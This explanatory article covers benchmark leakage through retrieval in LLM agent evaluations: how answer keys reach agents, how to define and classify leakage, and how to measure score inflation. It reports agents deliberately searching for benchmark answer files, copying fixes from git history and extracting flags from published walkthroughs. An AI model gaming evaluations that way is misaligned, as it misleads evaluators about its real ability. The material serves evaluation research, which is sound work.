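# Benchmark leakage through retrieval in LLM agent evaluations, and the protocols that control it

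## How benchmark information reaches an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with known correct answers or another agreed scoring method, that researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, and SWE-bench consists of real bugs from open-source software, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. A large language model (LLM) working alone attempts these tasks without looking anything up. An LLM agent works in steps and can call tools, such as web search, a file system or a code interpreter. If it has internet access, it may be able to find the benchmark's answers. Retrieval leakage is benchmark-specific information that reaches an agent through something it retrieves while solving a task. The resulting score overstates what the agent could do on a new task whose answer isn't online.

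A model needs software called a harness to work as an agent. The harness gives the agent its instructions and tools, runs it on the test tasks and records what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from an agent harness, which carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. "Harness" alone can refer to both. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The harness also affects leakage because it determines which websites the agent can open and which files it finds on its disk. Much of the evidence on retrieval leakage comes from reading trajectories, the full records of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results from each attempt at a task.

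### One task through the loop

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write the agent's loop down as a sequence. At step t the model reasons about what it has so far (τₜ), takes an action (aₜ) and receives an observation (oₜ), which is whatever the tool returned. For a question q that takes until step T, the trajectory is

H = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τ_T, a_T)}

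and the last action is the final answer. The model chooses each new thought and action on the basis of everything earlier in the sequence, so an answer that slips in at the third observation is still in view at the fortieth step. (In very long runs some harnesses compress the older steps into a summary to save room, but a summary can carry the answer along too.) Web search usually supplies two kinds of action. A search returns a ranked list of links with short snippets of text, and a visit opens one of those links and reads the page.

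*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) audits the trajectories of several search agents and includes an excerpt in which an agent retrieves a benchmark question along with its answer. The question asked in which years an African author, who later died in a road accident, had worked as a probation officer. After a long ordinary search, the agent found the years in independent sources. At the 131st recorded event, it reasoned that the question probably came from a benchmark and proposed searching for the exact text. It ran that search in the next event, and the results included a dataset record with the question and a field labelled "answer". In the following event, the agent gave its final answer, which matched.

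Pang and colleagues are careful with this case because the agent already had the years, so the leaked record may not have produced the correct answer. The excerpt does show that an agent can get from a suspicion to the answer key in three events, without opening a page.

### Where outside knowledge enters

Some outside knowledge comes from a knowledge base, a collection of papers, solutions, code or notes that somebody prepares before the test. The harness may paste this material into the agent's opening prompt or leave it for the agent to look up. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report a very small case of leakage by this route in TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The benchmark's official repository included an agent whose prompt contained a few worked examples, among them actual benchmark examples. The team discovered this only after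 paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they dropped that agent from their analysis. Larger knowledge bases carry the same risk. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that agents for machine-learning work often draw on the same public competitions that supply their test tasks.

Live web search is the broadest route by which benchmark information reaches an agent, and the evaluator can't control what people post online. Wang and colleagues show an example in which Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available search agent, was working on a question from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical exams. Partway through, the agent opened a page on the homework-help site Chegg that held the correct answer, abandoned its line of reasoning, and gave that answer. In an example from *Search-Time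 Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), Perplexity's agent Sonar Deep Research had already worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam when it found a copy of the exam with the answers. It compared its answer with the one in the copy and chose the copy's. Its own answer was wrong, so it got the question right only because of the leak.

In coding tasks, the answer may already be on the agent's disk. According to the research group Epoch AI, a SWE-bench task gives the model a codebase as it stood before a bug was fixed and a description of the issue, and the model writes a patch. The harness applies the patch, then checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and that those that passed before still do. The codebase normally comes with its history in git, a program that stores saved versions of a project, called commits. If the builders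 of the test environment restored the files to their state before the fix but left the later commits in place, the agent can read the fix there. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports this flaw in the containers of SWE-bench Multilingual, where agents could use identifiers in the task descriptions to locate the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes a case involving Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The agent found the commit that fixed the bug, displayed the change, and copied it into its working files with one git command.

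Memory carried over from earlier tasks is harder to spot, because each run can look clean on its own. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history left by previous trials. Those files were shared by accident, and Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. Other systems deliberately save lessons from one task to use on the next. Jin and colleagues do not count this as leakage in itself, because human practitioners gain experience in the same way. They object when the memory builds up across test tasks out of chronological order, so that an agent attempts an older competition after learning from its sequel.

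Earlier runs can also leave traces on the public web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes shopping sites that automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages, even when no product matches. An agent that types the clues of a test question into such a site may leave them there for later agents to find. The page in Anthropic's example contained only a string of clues in its address, which reveals far less than an answer key would.

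### Why copies of a test lie where agents look

Most copies of benchmark data exist because someone chose to publish them. Other researchers need a test's questions and answers to rerun it and compare results, so benchmark builders upload both to public hosts, chiefly Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, and GitHub, its counterpart for code. Some builders try to limit access. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are gated on Hugging Face, which means that users must be granted access before they can read the files. But Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access can upload the data again without the gate, and the leaks they recorded came from such third-party copies.

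Benchmark builders also embed canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that let model developers recognise a test file and leave it out of their training data. This works only if everyone who passes the file on keeps the string, and Han and colleagues found that some uploaders had removed it. Even an intact canary string does not stop a search tool from returning a page that contains the file.

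For many benchmarks, the questions or answers were public before the benchmark existed. MedQA and MedMCQA, another medical benchmark, take their questions from examinations, which exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums reproduce for students. Wang and colleagues found stronger signs of leakage in these older tests than in newer ones, and suggest that the older tests have had more time to be indexed, mirrored and discussed. Bug-fixing benchmarks similarly take their reference answers from fixes that were already public. Those fixes would remain available even if every copy of the benchmark were taken down.

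Research on a benchmark puts more copies of its questions and answers online. Papers often include an example or two, and Pang and colleagues found agents taking one labelled ground-truth answer from a conference paper and another from a case study, which also described how an earlier system had answered the question correctly on its second attempt. Evaluation logs can be worse, since they may contain the solution path as well as the answer. One agent in the same audit opened a set of old logs on Hugging Face and found a previous solver's final answer marked as correct. Another read a different model's search trajectory on GitHub. Routine maintenance can also expose answers. A user opened a GitHub issue to report a misspelt name in the answer key of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and in doing so posted the correct spelling publicly.

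Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs spread benchmark data beyond its original source. But outsiders also use published logs to check for leakage, so Han and colleagues released the complete logs of their own experiments for others to audit.

Copies of benchmark questions on the web are easy to find because the questions tend to be long and unusually specific. A query that quotes a question exactly will match few pages other than those copies. Agents sometimes look for copies deliberately. In Pang and colleagues' audit, one agent guessed that its question belonged to a benchmark called DeepHalluBench, reasoned that the data file might include the answers, and fetched the file. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-assistance tasks, in which agents obtained the reference answer from Hugging Face or from a paper on the preprint server arXiv.

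How often this happens also depends on the search tool. When Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025, the agents' searches almost never returned a Hugging Face link. They guessed that those companies' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. That finding may not be safe to rely on now, because a year later Wang and colleagues recorded Gemini Deep Research opening web pages that contained both a MedQA question and its answer.

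### In the context or in the weights

Researchers first studied benchmark leakage as training contamination, in which a model's training data includes test material, so the model can answer from memory. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, produced it deliberately by further training four small models on benchmark material. In their most extreme setting, which included the test sets themselves, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 42.87 to 75.05. LLaMA-65B, fifty times its size and without the extra training, scored 64.50.

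In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for benchmark leakage in 31 publicly available models, using two mathematics benchmarks. They distinguished an input leak, where the training data contain only the question, from an input-output leak, where they also contain the answer. About half the models showed signs of having learned from the benchmarks' practice questions, and some possibly from the test questions too. In August 2025, Han and colleagues introduced the term "search-time contamination" for the version that affects search agents, where retrieved material gives clues to an answer because it derives from the test itself. Jain cites an earlier study, from 2024, that found answers to coding benchmarks leaking through public sources.

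Retrieval leakage puts benchmark information in the context, the text the model processes during a single run. Training contamination puts it in the weights, the numbers that are set by training and stay the same from run to run. A test can have one problem without the other. For example, a question written after a model was trained cannot be in its weights, but a search agent can find the answer if the question's author posts it online. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, notes that search-time contamination inflates scores even on benchmarks that were clean when they were built.

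Leakage through retrieval is also easier to demonstrate, because a complete trajectory contains the leaked text. Researchers usually have to infer contamination in the weights. Xu and colleagues did so by comparing how well a model predicted a question's original wording with how well it predicted a paraphrase. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls statistical probes for memorised test sets noisy and contested.

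Retrieval leakage and training contamination need different remedies. If an agent can retrieve the answer, an evaluator can block the source and give the same model the same question again. If the model has memorised the answer, removing it would require training a new model, so the usual remedies are to keep test material out of the training data beforehand or to write new questions afterwards. Blocking sources can't replace filtering the training data, or the reverse, because blocking Hugging Face does not remove memorised answers from a model and filtering does not stop an agent from reading the answer during the test.

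Pang and colleagues tested for memorisation on BrowseComp by taking away the agent's tools. With no web or file access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions, against an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller models with downloadable weights. They discuss this result as internal leakage, their term for what a model has memorised about a benchmark in training, but then attribute it to the growing breadth of what models know. The second explanation seems safer. The score cannot distinguish a model that has learned a great many facts from one that has seen the answer key, since both would do well. Either way, trajectories become harder to interpret, because a model that already suspects the answer may use search only to confirm it. An agent that finds a leaked record late in a run could be copying the answer or checking one it had from the start.

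## Deciding which retrieved information counts as leakage

A search agent may open dozens of pages to answer one question, and most of them will help. Because search is meant to help, an evaluator needs a rule that separates leakage from ordinary research. It is best to write the rule before the first run, because afterwards everyone can see which model gains from a lenient interpretation.

### Starting from what the score should show

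Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Whether a retrieved page counts as leakage therefore depends on what the task is intended to measure. For example, a published study that answers the question could invalidate a test of reasoning but be a legitimate result in a test of literature search.

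According to CAISI's *Background*, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent matters for measurement whether or not the model understood that it was doing so. An agent's score is equally unreliable whether it found an answer key by accident or searched for one deliberately.

When CAISI reread its own prompts, it found such rules too strict on one benchmark and too loose on another. On CVE-Bench, where agents must write an exploit for a known software vulnerability, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about the vulnerability. But human researchers routinely download the vulnerable program's source code to study it, and CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to do the same. The new wording, given in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, lets agents download and inspect the source code but not look up detailed analyses or exploit code.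 On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the prompt had never told agents not to search for published walkthroughs. Clearer prompts also reduced false alarms when CAISI used language models to review its logs.

Evaluators can also use different settings without realizing it. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark, with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether agents should have access, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

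### Two definitions

Han and colleagues count retrieved clues as search-time contamination only if they are present "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". Their abstract gives a narrower definition, which requires the source to contain the test question, or a near-duplicate, alongside its answer. A blog post that discusses a benchmark question and hints at the answer would meet the first definition but not the second.

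Jin and colleagues test agents on past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They count as leakage any information about the target task, the one on which the agent is scored, that "would not be available when solving a genuinely new task". The plainest example is the task's own winning solution. CAISI's similar notion of "solution contamination" covers information that goes beyond both what the evaluator intended and what the realistic setting would offer.

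Both definitions cover an uploaded copy of the answer key, but they give different results for material that does not derive from the benchmark. Cybench takes its tasks from past hacking competitions, in which contestants had to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a vulnerable system. Contestants and organisers often post walkthroughs after a competition ends. CAISI found that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, solved Cybench tasks with the help of such pages. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the characters that mark a flag, and submitted the match. The walkthrough derives from the original competition rather than from Cybench, so it is not a contaminated source if the definition from Han and colleagues is read strictly. It does count as contaminated under the definition from Jin and colleagues, because a new challenge would have no walkthrough.

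The wider definition works better here, and also for a bug fix that the software's maintainers published long before anyone built a benchmark from it. Han and colleagues don't seem to follow the strict definition themselves. They say that people who write questions from online material may already have contributed to contamination by doing so, which makes sense only if pages older than the questions can count. Adopting the wider definition loses little, because it still covers clues derived from a test set, which would be missing for a new task.

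This definition is harder to apply than one based on a page's origin. An evaluator can often check where a page came from, and a page older than the benchmark is very unlikely to derive from it. But evaluators have to imagine what would be available for a "genuinely new task", and two evaluators may imagine different tasks. The definition works only after someone has described the new task in writing.

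### Three levels of severity

Wang and colleagues sort leakage by how much the retrieved material gives away.

- **Metadata leakage** occurs when search results point to the benchmark itself, for example through a link to a Hugging Face dataset with "medqa" in its address. The agent has not yet opened anything.
- **Context leakage** occurs when the agent retrieves the wording of the test question, or very specific context for it, without the answer label. An example is the article from which somebody wrote the question.
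- **Answer leakage** occurs when the retrieved text contains both the question and its correct answer. The DeepHalluBench file that one agent fetched is a clear case: the record it found had the question in one field and "Three Months" in the field marked "answer".

Wang and colleagues classify each step separately, so a single run can include all three. Their definition of answer leakage excludes practice questions about similar patients with a different age or different lab values, and clinical guidelines from which the agent could deduce the answer.

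Metadata leakage is best treated as a warning. Wang and colleagues detect it by matching web addresses against a list that includes all of GitHub and common words such as "test", "quiz" and "question", so a page about a blood test could easily match. They found that metadata leakage was not reliably associated with higher accuracy, whereas answer leakage usually was.

These levels suit tests in which each question has a short, fixed answer. Bug-fixing tasks and machine-learning competitions have no such answer, but a published fix or a winner's code gives away the solution in the same way. An evaluator who applies the three levels to these tasks should state that a working solution counts as answer leakage. Otherwise the most damaging material would be assigned to the middle level or left unclassified.

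### Hard cases

Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent, seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, more than the general web. Wang and colleagues found no leakage when they tested it on 100 MedQA questions. They suspected that a benchmark built from PubMed would give a different result, so they also tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which come from PubMed abstracts and are answered yes, no or maybe. They reported a leakage rate of 78%, although an appendix to the same paper gives 65 questions out of 100. They concluded that the risk comes from overlap between the sources an agent can search and those used to build the benchmark, so curated sources remove the risk only where that overlap is small.

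Whether those answers are invalid depends on what the score is meant to show. In its standard form, PubMedQA supplies the abstract with the question because it tests whether a model can interpret the reported results. An agent that finds the abstract therefore has roughly what the standard test would have supplied. If the score is meant to show that an agent can find and read published evidence, retrieving the abstract is fair, since a new question of that kind would also have its abstract on PubMed. The abstract is leakage if the score is meant to show that an agent can work out the result of an unpublished study. Even in the first case, retrieved abstracts need checking, because published abstracts usually end with the researchers' conclusion and so may reveal more than the text supplied in the standard test.

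An agent answering a BrowseComp question is meant to find the fact on an independent page. In the case of the African author's years as a probation officer, the agent found such a page first and the dataset record afterwards, so only the record was leakage. Pang and colleagues make the same distinction for research papers. They don't object to agents reading papers in general, but they do object to a case in which an agent opened a conference paper with the stated goal of finding "the ground truth answer" to its current question.

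A page can count as leakage even when the agent could have answered correctly without it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a multi-agent setup as unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. Evaluators should classify pages by rule and separately measure how much they helped the agent.

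A competition's winning solution can leak through a related competition. Jin and colleagues' collection includes the first and second editions of Kaggle's AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize. According to its description, the second edition builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal entries reuses code from the first edition's winner. Jin and colleagues point out that if the first edition is the target task, an evaluator who excludes only that edition by name lets its winning code back in through the second. If the second edition is the target, material from the first is fair to use, because anyone entering a sequel can study the earlier edition. They apply the same reasoning to March Machine Learning Mania, a recurring contest in predicting a sports tournament.

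A paper can describe the winning method without naming the task. A text search for the benchmark's name would miss it, so the evaluator has to check the paper's history. Jin and colleagues accept a competition as a source of advice only if the target task could not have influenced it, and the same test works for papers. If the method was published before the competition began, every entrant could have read about it, and choosing it from hundreds of others was part of the task. If the winners wrote the paper afterwards, it reveals which method works on this particular data, which is information nobody facing a new competition would have. Some later papers are harder to classify, such as one in which an unrelated team tries its own method on the competition's data. It is safer to count a paper as leakage if it reports what worked on the target's data.

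**General advice for the domain.** Jin and colleagues had one agent compile advice from competitions on COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales. They gave the advice to a second agent for a new task, forecasting the electricity use and production of Estonian customers with solar panels. It included a warning to use only figures that would already have been published at the time of the forecast. Over six runs, the average error fell from 228 to 64.8. The advice was not leakage, though a gain that large might look suspicious, because it came from other tasks, and each piece had a record of the passages behind it. The same advice would be leakage if someone had distilled it from the target competition's winning entries, however general it sounded.

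CAISI considers it legitimate for agents to consult documentation, cheat sheets and FactorDB, a database of factored numbers, in cryptography challenges. That seems right for numbers that would be in the database anyway. But if an earlier contestant had entered the factors of the number used in the challenge, the agent would be looking up part of that person's solution.

### Is finding the answer a skill?

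Real users don't work under any of these rules. They have the whole web available, and if the answer to their question is already posted somewhere, they would like the agent to find it. One could argue that an agent that recognises a question and finds its answer online has done its job well, and that a test that forbids this measures performance under an artificial restriction.

CAISI accepts that for some tasks full internet access may be necessary, or the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's ability. It also warns that overly strict rules hide real ability. Pang and colleagues allow that using benchmark material may be acceptable in everyday use.

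People mostly read benchmark scores as predictions of performance on new tasks, whose answers have not been posted online. Wang and colleagues argue that copying answers from the web leads to poor performance on questions the web does not cover. They did not test this directly, but it is hard to see how it could be false, since skill at finding posted answers does not help when there are none. Leakage also distorts comparisons between models. CAISI observes that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. In its logs, only o3 and GPT-5, out of more than a dozen models, solved Cybench challenges from online solutions, so a comparison between those two and the rest partly reflects which models looked for solutions online.

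Han and colleagues argue that a benchmark built to test reasoning, such as Humanity's Last Exam, cannot also test search. Its writers made up new questions that require reasoning but don't necessarily depend on recent or hard-to-find information, and its scoring doesn't measure how well an agent searches. SimpleQA's creators say that all of its short factual questions can be answered with knowledge from before the end of 2023. For search agents, Han and colleagues recommend benchmarks designed to test search, such as BrowseComp and Mind2Web 2.

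Looking things up is legitimate on search benchmarks, and on PubMedQA if it is used to test finding evidence. Even there, only independent sources are legitimate, because a user's own question doesn't come with an answer key. Looking things up is not legitimate on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and MedQA, because their scores are meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, such as a new patient's case, which won't have a solution posted on a site like Chegg.

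It is less clear whether an existing fix counts as leakage in bug-fixing tasks. CAISI says that an agent fixing real software could not look ahead to see how someone else had solved the exact problem. That is true for a maintainer facing a new bug, which is the situation most readers take a SWE-bench score to represent. But when a company runs an old version of a library, a later release may already contain the fix, and a good engineer would check. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent could help such a company can fairly let the agent read later releases, but should present the result as a measure of that rather than of the ability to repair new bugs.

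### A decision procedure

1. Complete the sentence "A high score will show that the agent can …" and name the person whose work the test stands for, such as a maintainer with a new bug or a doctor looking for published evidence.
2. Describe one genuinely new task of that kind. List what would already be online on the day someone set it. Documentation, older papers and earlier editions usually belong on the list. Solutions to the task and discussions of it do not.
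3. Turn the list into permitted and forbidden kinds of information, with an example of each. Put the same wording into the agent's instructions, and leave out any rule that nobody will enforce.
4. Have two people apply the rule separately to some trial runs, and reword it wherever they disagree. CAISI did much the same with several language models as reviewers, using their disagreements to find unclear rules. Then fix the wording before the scored runs begin.
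5. For each doubtful item that an agent retrieves, go down these questions and stop at the first "yes".
   - Is it a copy of the test question with its answer key? This is answer leakage on every benchmark, including search benchmarks.
   - Does it exist only because someone solved this task? Fixes, walkthroughs, winners' papers and advice distilled from them are all leakage. Count a complete working solution as answer leakage.
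   - Is it a copy of the question without the answer? This is context leakage.
   - Is it the passage from which someone wrote the question? Permit it if the sentence in step 1 is about finding published information. Otherwise it is context leakage.
   - Is it only a link or title that points to the benchmark? Record metadata leakage and read the following steps closely, but don't mark the answer wrong on this ground alone.
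   - If every answer is "no", treat the item as ordinary research, however much it helped.
6. If nobody can establish where an item came from, mark it as unresolved and calculate the score both with and without that question.

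## Measuring how far leakage raises a score

A count of leaked questions doesn't show how much the leaks were worth, because the agent might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. To find out, an evaluator can do a blocked rerun, which means running the same questions again with the leaking source removed. The part of the score that disappears is the inflation:

inflation = leakage rate × (accuracy on leaked questions − accuracy on the same questions with the leak removed)

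The formula comes from splitting the benchmark into leaked questions and the rest. Let r be the share of questions that leaked, L the agent's accuracy on them, B its accuracy on them in the blocked rerun, and N its accuracy on the other questions. The reported score is rL + (1 − r)N and the corrected score is rB + (1 − r)N, so the inflation is r(L − B). If 10 questions out of 100 leaked, and the agent got 9 of them right with the leak and 6 without it, the inflation is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

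Even without a rerun, the formula shows that inflation can't exceed either the leakage rate or the share of all test questions that were leaked and that the agent answered correctly. An evaluator who marks every leaked answer wrong lowers the score by that second amount.

### Checking the formula on BrowseComp

Pang and colleagues audited five search agents on BrowseComp and measured every term in the formula for each. They compared each agent's accuracy on its leaked questions with and without safeguards that filtered web pages and restricted file access.

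| Agent | Leakage rate | Accuracy on leaked questions, no safeguards | Same questions, with safeguards | Inflation by the formula | Reported drop in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 | 5.1 (63.4 to 58.3) |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.5 | 2.7 (68.6 to 65.9) |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 (70.2 to 69.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 (71.3 to 70.8) |
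| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.2 | 0.1 (64.2 to 64.1) |

The formula comes within 0.2 points of the reported drop every time. This checks the arithmetic more than it provides independent confirmation, because the team most likely replaced only the results for the leaked questions. If they had rerun all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, scores on the unleaked ones would have moved a little by chance, and the match would probably be looser.

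The leakage rate alone would have been a poor guide to how much leakage raised each score. BigBang-V1 leaked more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell by about the same amount with safeguards because it could still answer most of its leaked questions. The percentages for Agents-A1 correspond to about 142 leaked questions, of which it answered 130 correctly without safeguards and 66 with them. For Apodex-mini, they correspond to 42 leaked questions, of which it answered 34 correctly without safeguards and 32 with them, so its entire drop comes from two questions.

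The correction didn't change the order of these five agents, but it put a sixth, Pang and colleagues' own Glasseeker-9B, ahead of Agents-A1. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6% with the safeguards on, which is below Agents-A1's uncorrected score and above its corrected one. Pang and colleagues have an obvious interest in that comparison, but a gap of 45 points on 142 questions is too large for their choice of method to explain.

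The safeguards could make the estimate too high or too low. They block whole sections of sites such as GitHub, so an agent may lose some legitimate pages along with the leaks, which would make the drop in score too large. Leaks that the audit missed would make the drop too small.

A blocked rerun can lower a score much less than marking leaked answers wrong. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows both methods. In the multi-agent BrowseComp evaluation, 8 of 11 flagged answers stayed correct in the rerun, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. For the best single-agent score, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections are 0.24 points, but the single-agent one is an upper bound, because some of those three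 answers might have stayed correct in a rerun.

### Perplexity's agents on three benchmarks

Han and colleagues ran the first experiments on leakage through web search. They tested Perplexity's search agents Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research, using the public versions available in May and June 2025. They chose these agents mainly because Perplexity let users exclude websites and filter results by date. They counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a link to a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark. Because GPQA is small, they ran it four times and counted each attempt at a question separately.

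| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

They first compared each agent's accuracy on leaked questions with its accuracy on the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy on leaked questions was more than 10 points higher for Sonar Pro and 20 points higher for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every leaked question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, while Sonar Deep Research scored only 1.3 points higher on leaked questions. On GPQA, accuracy on leaked attempts was no higher than on the others, and in some cases slightly lower.

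The abstract of the workshop version by Han and colleagues mentions "an up to 20% difference on HLE" (Humanity's Last Exam). This is the gap between two groups of questions, not a 20-point rise in the overall score. The leaked group is 3.4% of the test, so even if the leak caused the whole gap, it would add about 0.7 points to the overall score.

The leaked questions might just be easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. In the formula, that drop gives inflation of roughly 0.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.2 on SimpleQA and between 0.3 and 0.6 on GPQA. These figures are rough because they apply one rounded drop to every agent and benchmark. They may also be too low, since an agent that can't open Hugging Face may find the same question on another site.

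Leakage affected 3% of the questions but inflated the score by only about half a point. That could swap two models that are almost tied, but it couldn't erase the 2.2-point lead that OpenAI's o3 had over its o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, which Han and colleagues cite to argue that a 3% leakage rate matters.

They also tested the agents under five search conditions:

- **Default:** the agent searches the web normally.
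- **No Search:** it has no websites to search and must rely on what the model knows.
- **Blocked HF:** it can use the whole web except Hugging Face.
- **Only HF:** it can use nothing but Hugging Face.
- **Date Cutoff:** it can retrieve only pages dated at least one day before the benchmark's release.

Search raised scores substantially on two of the benchmarks. Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. The date cutoff also lowered scores on both benchmarks, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, but they stayed well above the scores without search.

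The gap between Default and Date Cutoff combines the effect of leaks with that of legitimate pages, and the experiment can't separate the two, so the gap doesn't measure the total inflation from leaks across all websites. A date cutoff targets copies of a benchmark because they can't appear before its release, but it also removes legitimate newer pages. Perplexity's filter also depends on dates that some pages lack.

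GPQA scores barely changed under any of the five conditions. Han and colleagues attribute this to the models being able to answer most GPQA questions without going online, so that neither search nor a leak helps much. Yet in the blocked rerun, Sonar Deep Research lost accuracy on the GPQA questions that had leaked. Both results would make sense if its leaked questions were harder than average. The leak would then have raised its accuracy on them to about the usual level, and comparing them with the other questions would not reveal the leak's effect.

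### Six medical benchmarks

Wang and colleagues studied more kinds of leakage and more websites, but mostly tested one agent. They ran Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical and biological benchmarks, because it is cheap and its complete trajectories are visible. For MMLU and MedMCQA they used only the longer half of the questions, reasoning that short ones tend to test plain recall. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The last column below gives the ceiling, which is how far the agent's score would fall if every leaked answer counted as wrong.

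| Benchmark | Questions | With answer leakage | Correct among those | Score with search | Score without search | Ceiling on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 33 | 91.3% | 89.0% | 2.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 41 | 94.9% | 92.0% | 7.5 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 481 | 87.3% | 72.5% | 23.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 17 | 40.6% | 28.5% | 0.7 |
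| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 3 | 24.8% | 15.4% | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 8 | 76.2% | 73.2% | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues grouped questions by the severity of the leak and compared the groups, assuming that they were about equally difficult. They didn't rerun the leaked questions with the source removed.

Accuracy was very high on questions where the agent retrieved the answer. On MedXpertQA, the agent got 74% of the questions with answer leakage right, against 41% overall. Accuracy on questions with metadata leakage was higher on four benchmarks and lower on MedQA and MedMCQA. Results were often worse when the agent found the wording of the question without its answer. On MedMCQA, it got 62% of those questions right, lower than its score on the whole benchmark without search.

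The team also measured the effect of leakage within a run. Tongyi Deep Research often gives a tentative answer while it is still working, so they compared its answer at the step where a leak occurred with its answer one step later. After answer leakage, the share of correct tentative answers rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA, from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA, and from 8% to 48% on MedXpertQA. Context leakage had a weaker effect, for example raising the share from 5% to 23% on MedQA. After metadata leakage, the share fell on all six benchmarks.

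These jumps overstate the leak's effect because a step with no tentative answer counted as wrong. An agent that was close to the right answer but hadn't yet written it down would look as if it had got the answer from the leak. A smaller error understates the effect. Websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which misled the agent for a step or two before it corrected itself.

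To use all the steps of a run, Wang and colleagues borrowed a method from medical statistics, the Cox proportional hazards model. Researchers normally use it to study how long patients survive. Here, time is the number of steps, and the event is the agent's first correct answer. The model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

where h(t) is the chance of reaching the correct answer at step t for a run that hasn't reached it before, and h₀(t) is that chance when nothing has leaked. Each x is 0 until its type of leakage (metadata, context or answer) has occurred, and 1 from then on. The hazard ratio for a type of leakage is exp(β). A ratio of 2 means that, at any given step, a run in which that leak has occurred is twice as likely to reach the correct answer as one in which it hasn't.

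For answer leakage, the ratio was about 2.2 on MMLU, MedMCQA and Medbullets, 2.5 on MedXpertQA, 4.2 on MedQA and 8.9 on HLE-149. The HLE-149 figure is based on so few leaks that its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32. For metadata leakage, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks. This is probably because the agent searches longest when it is stuck, and longer searches turn up more links to the dataset, rather than because seeing those links makes its answers worse.

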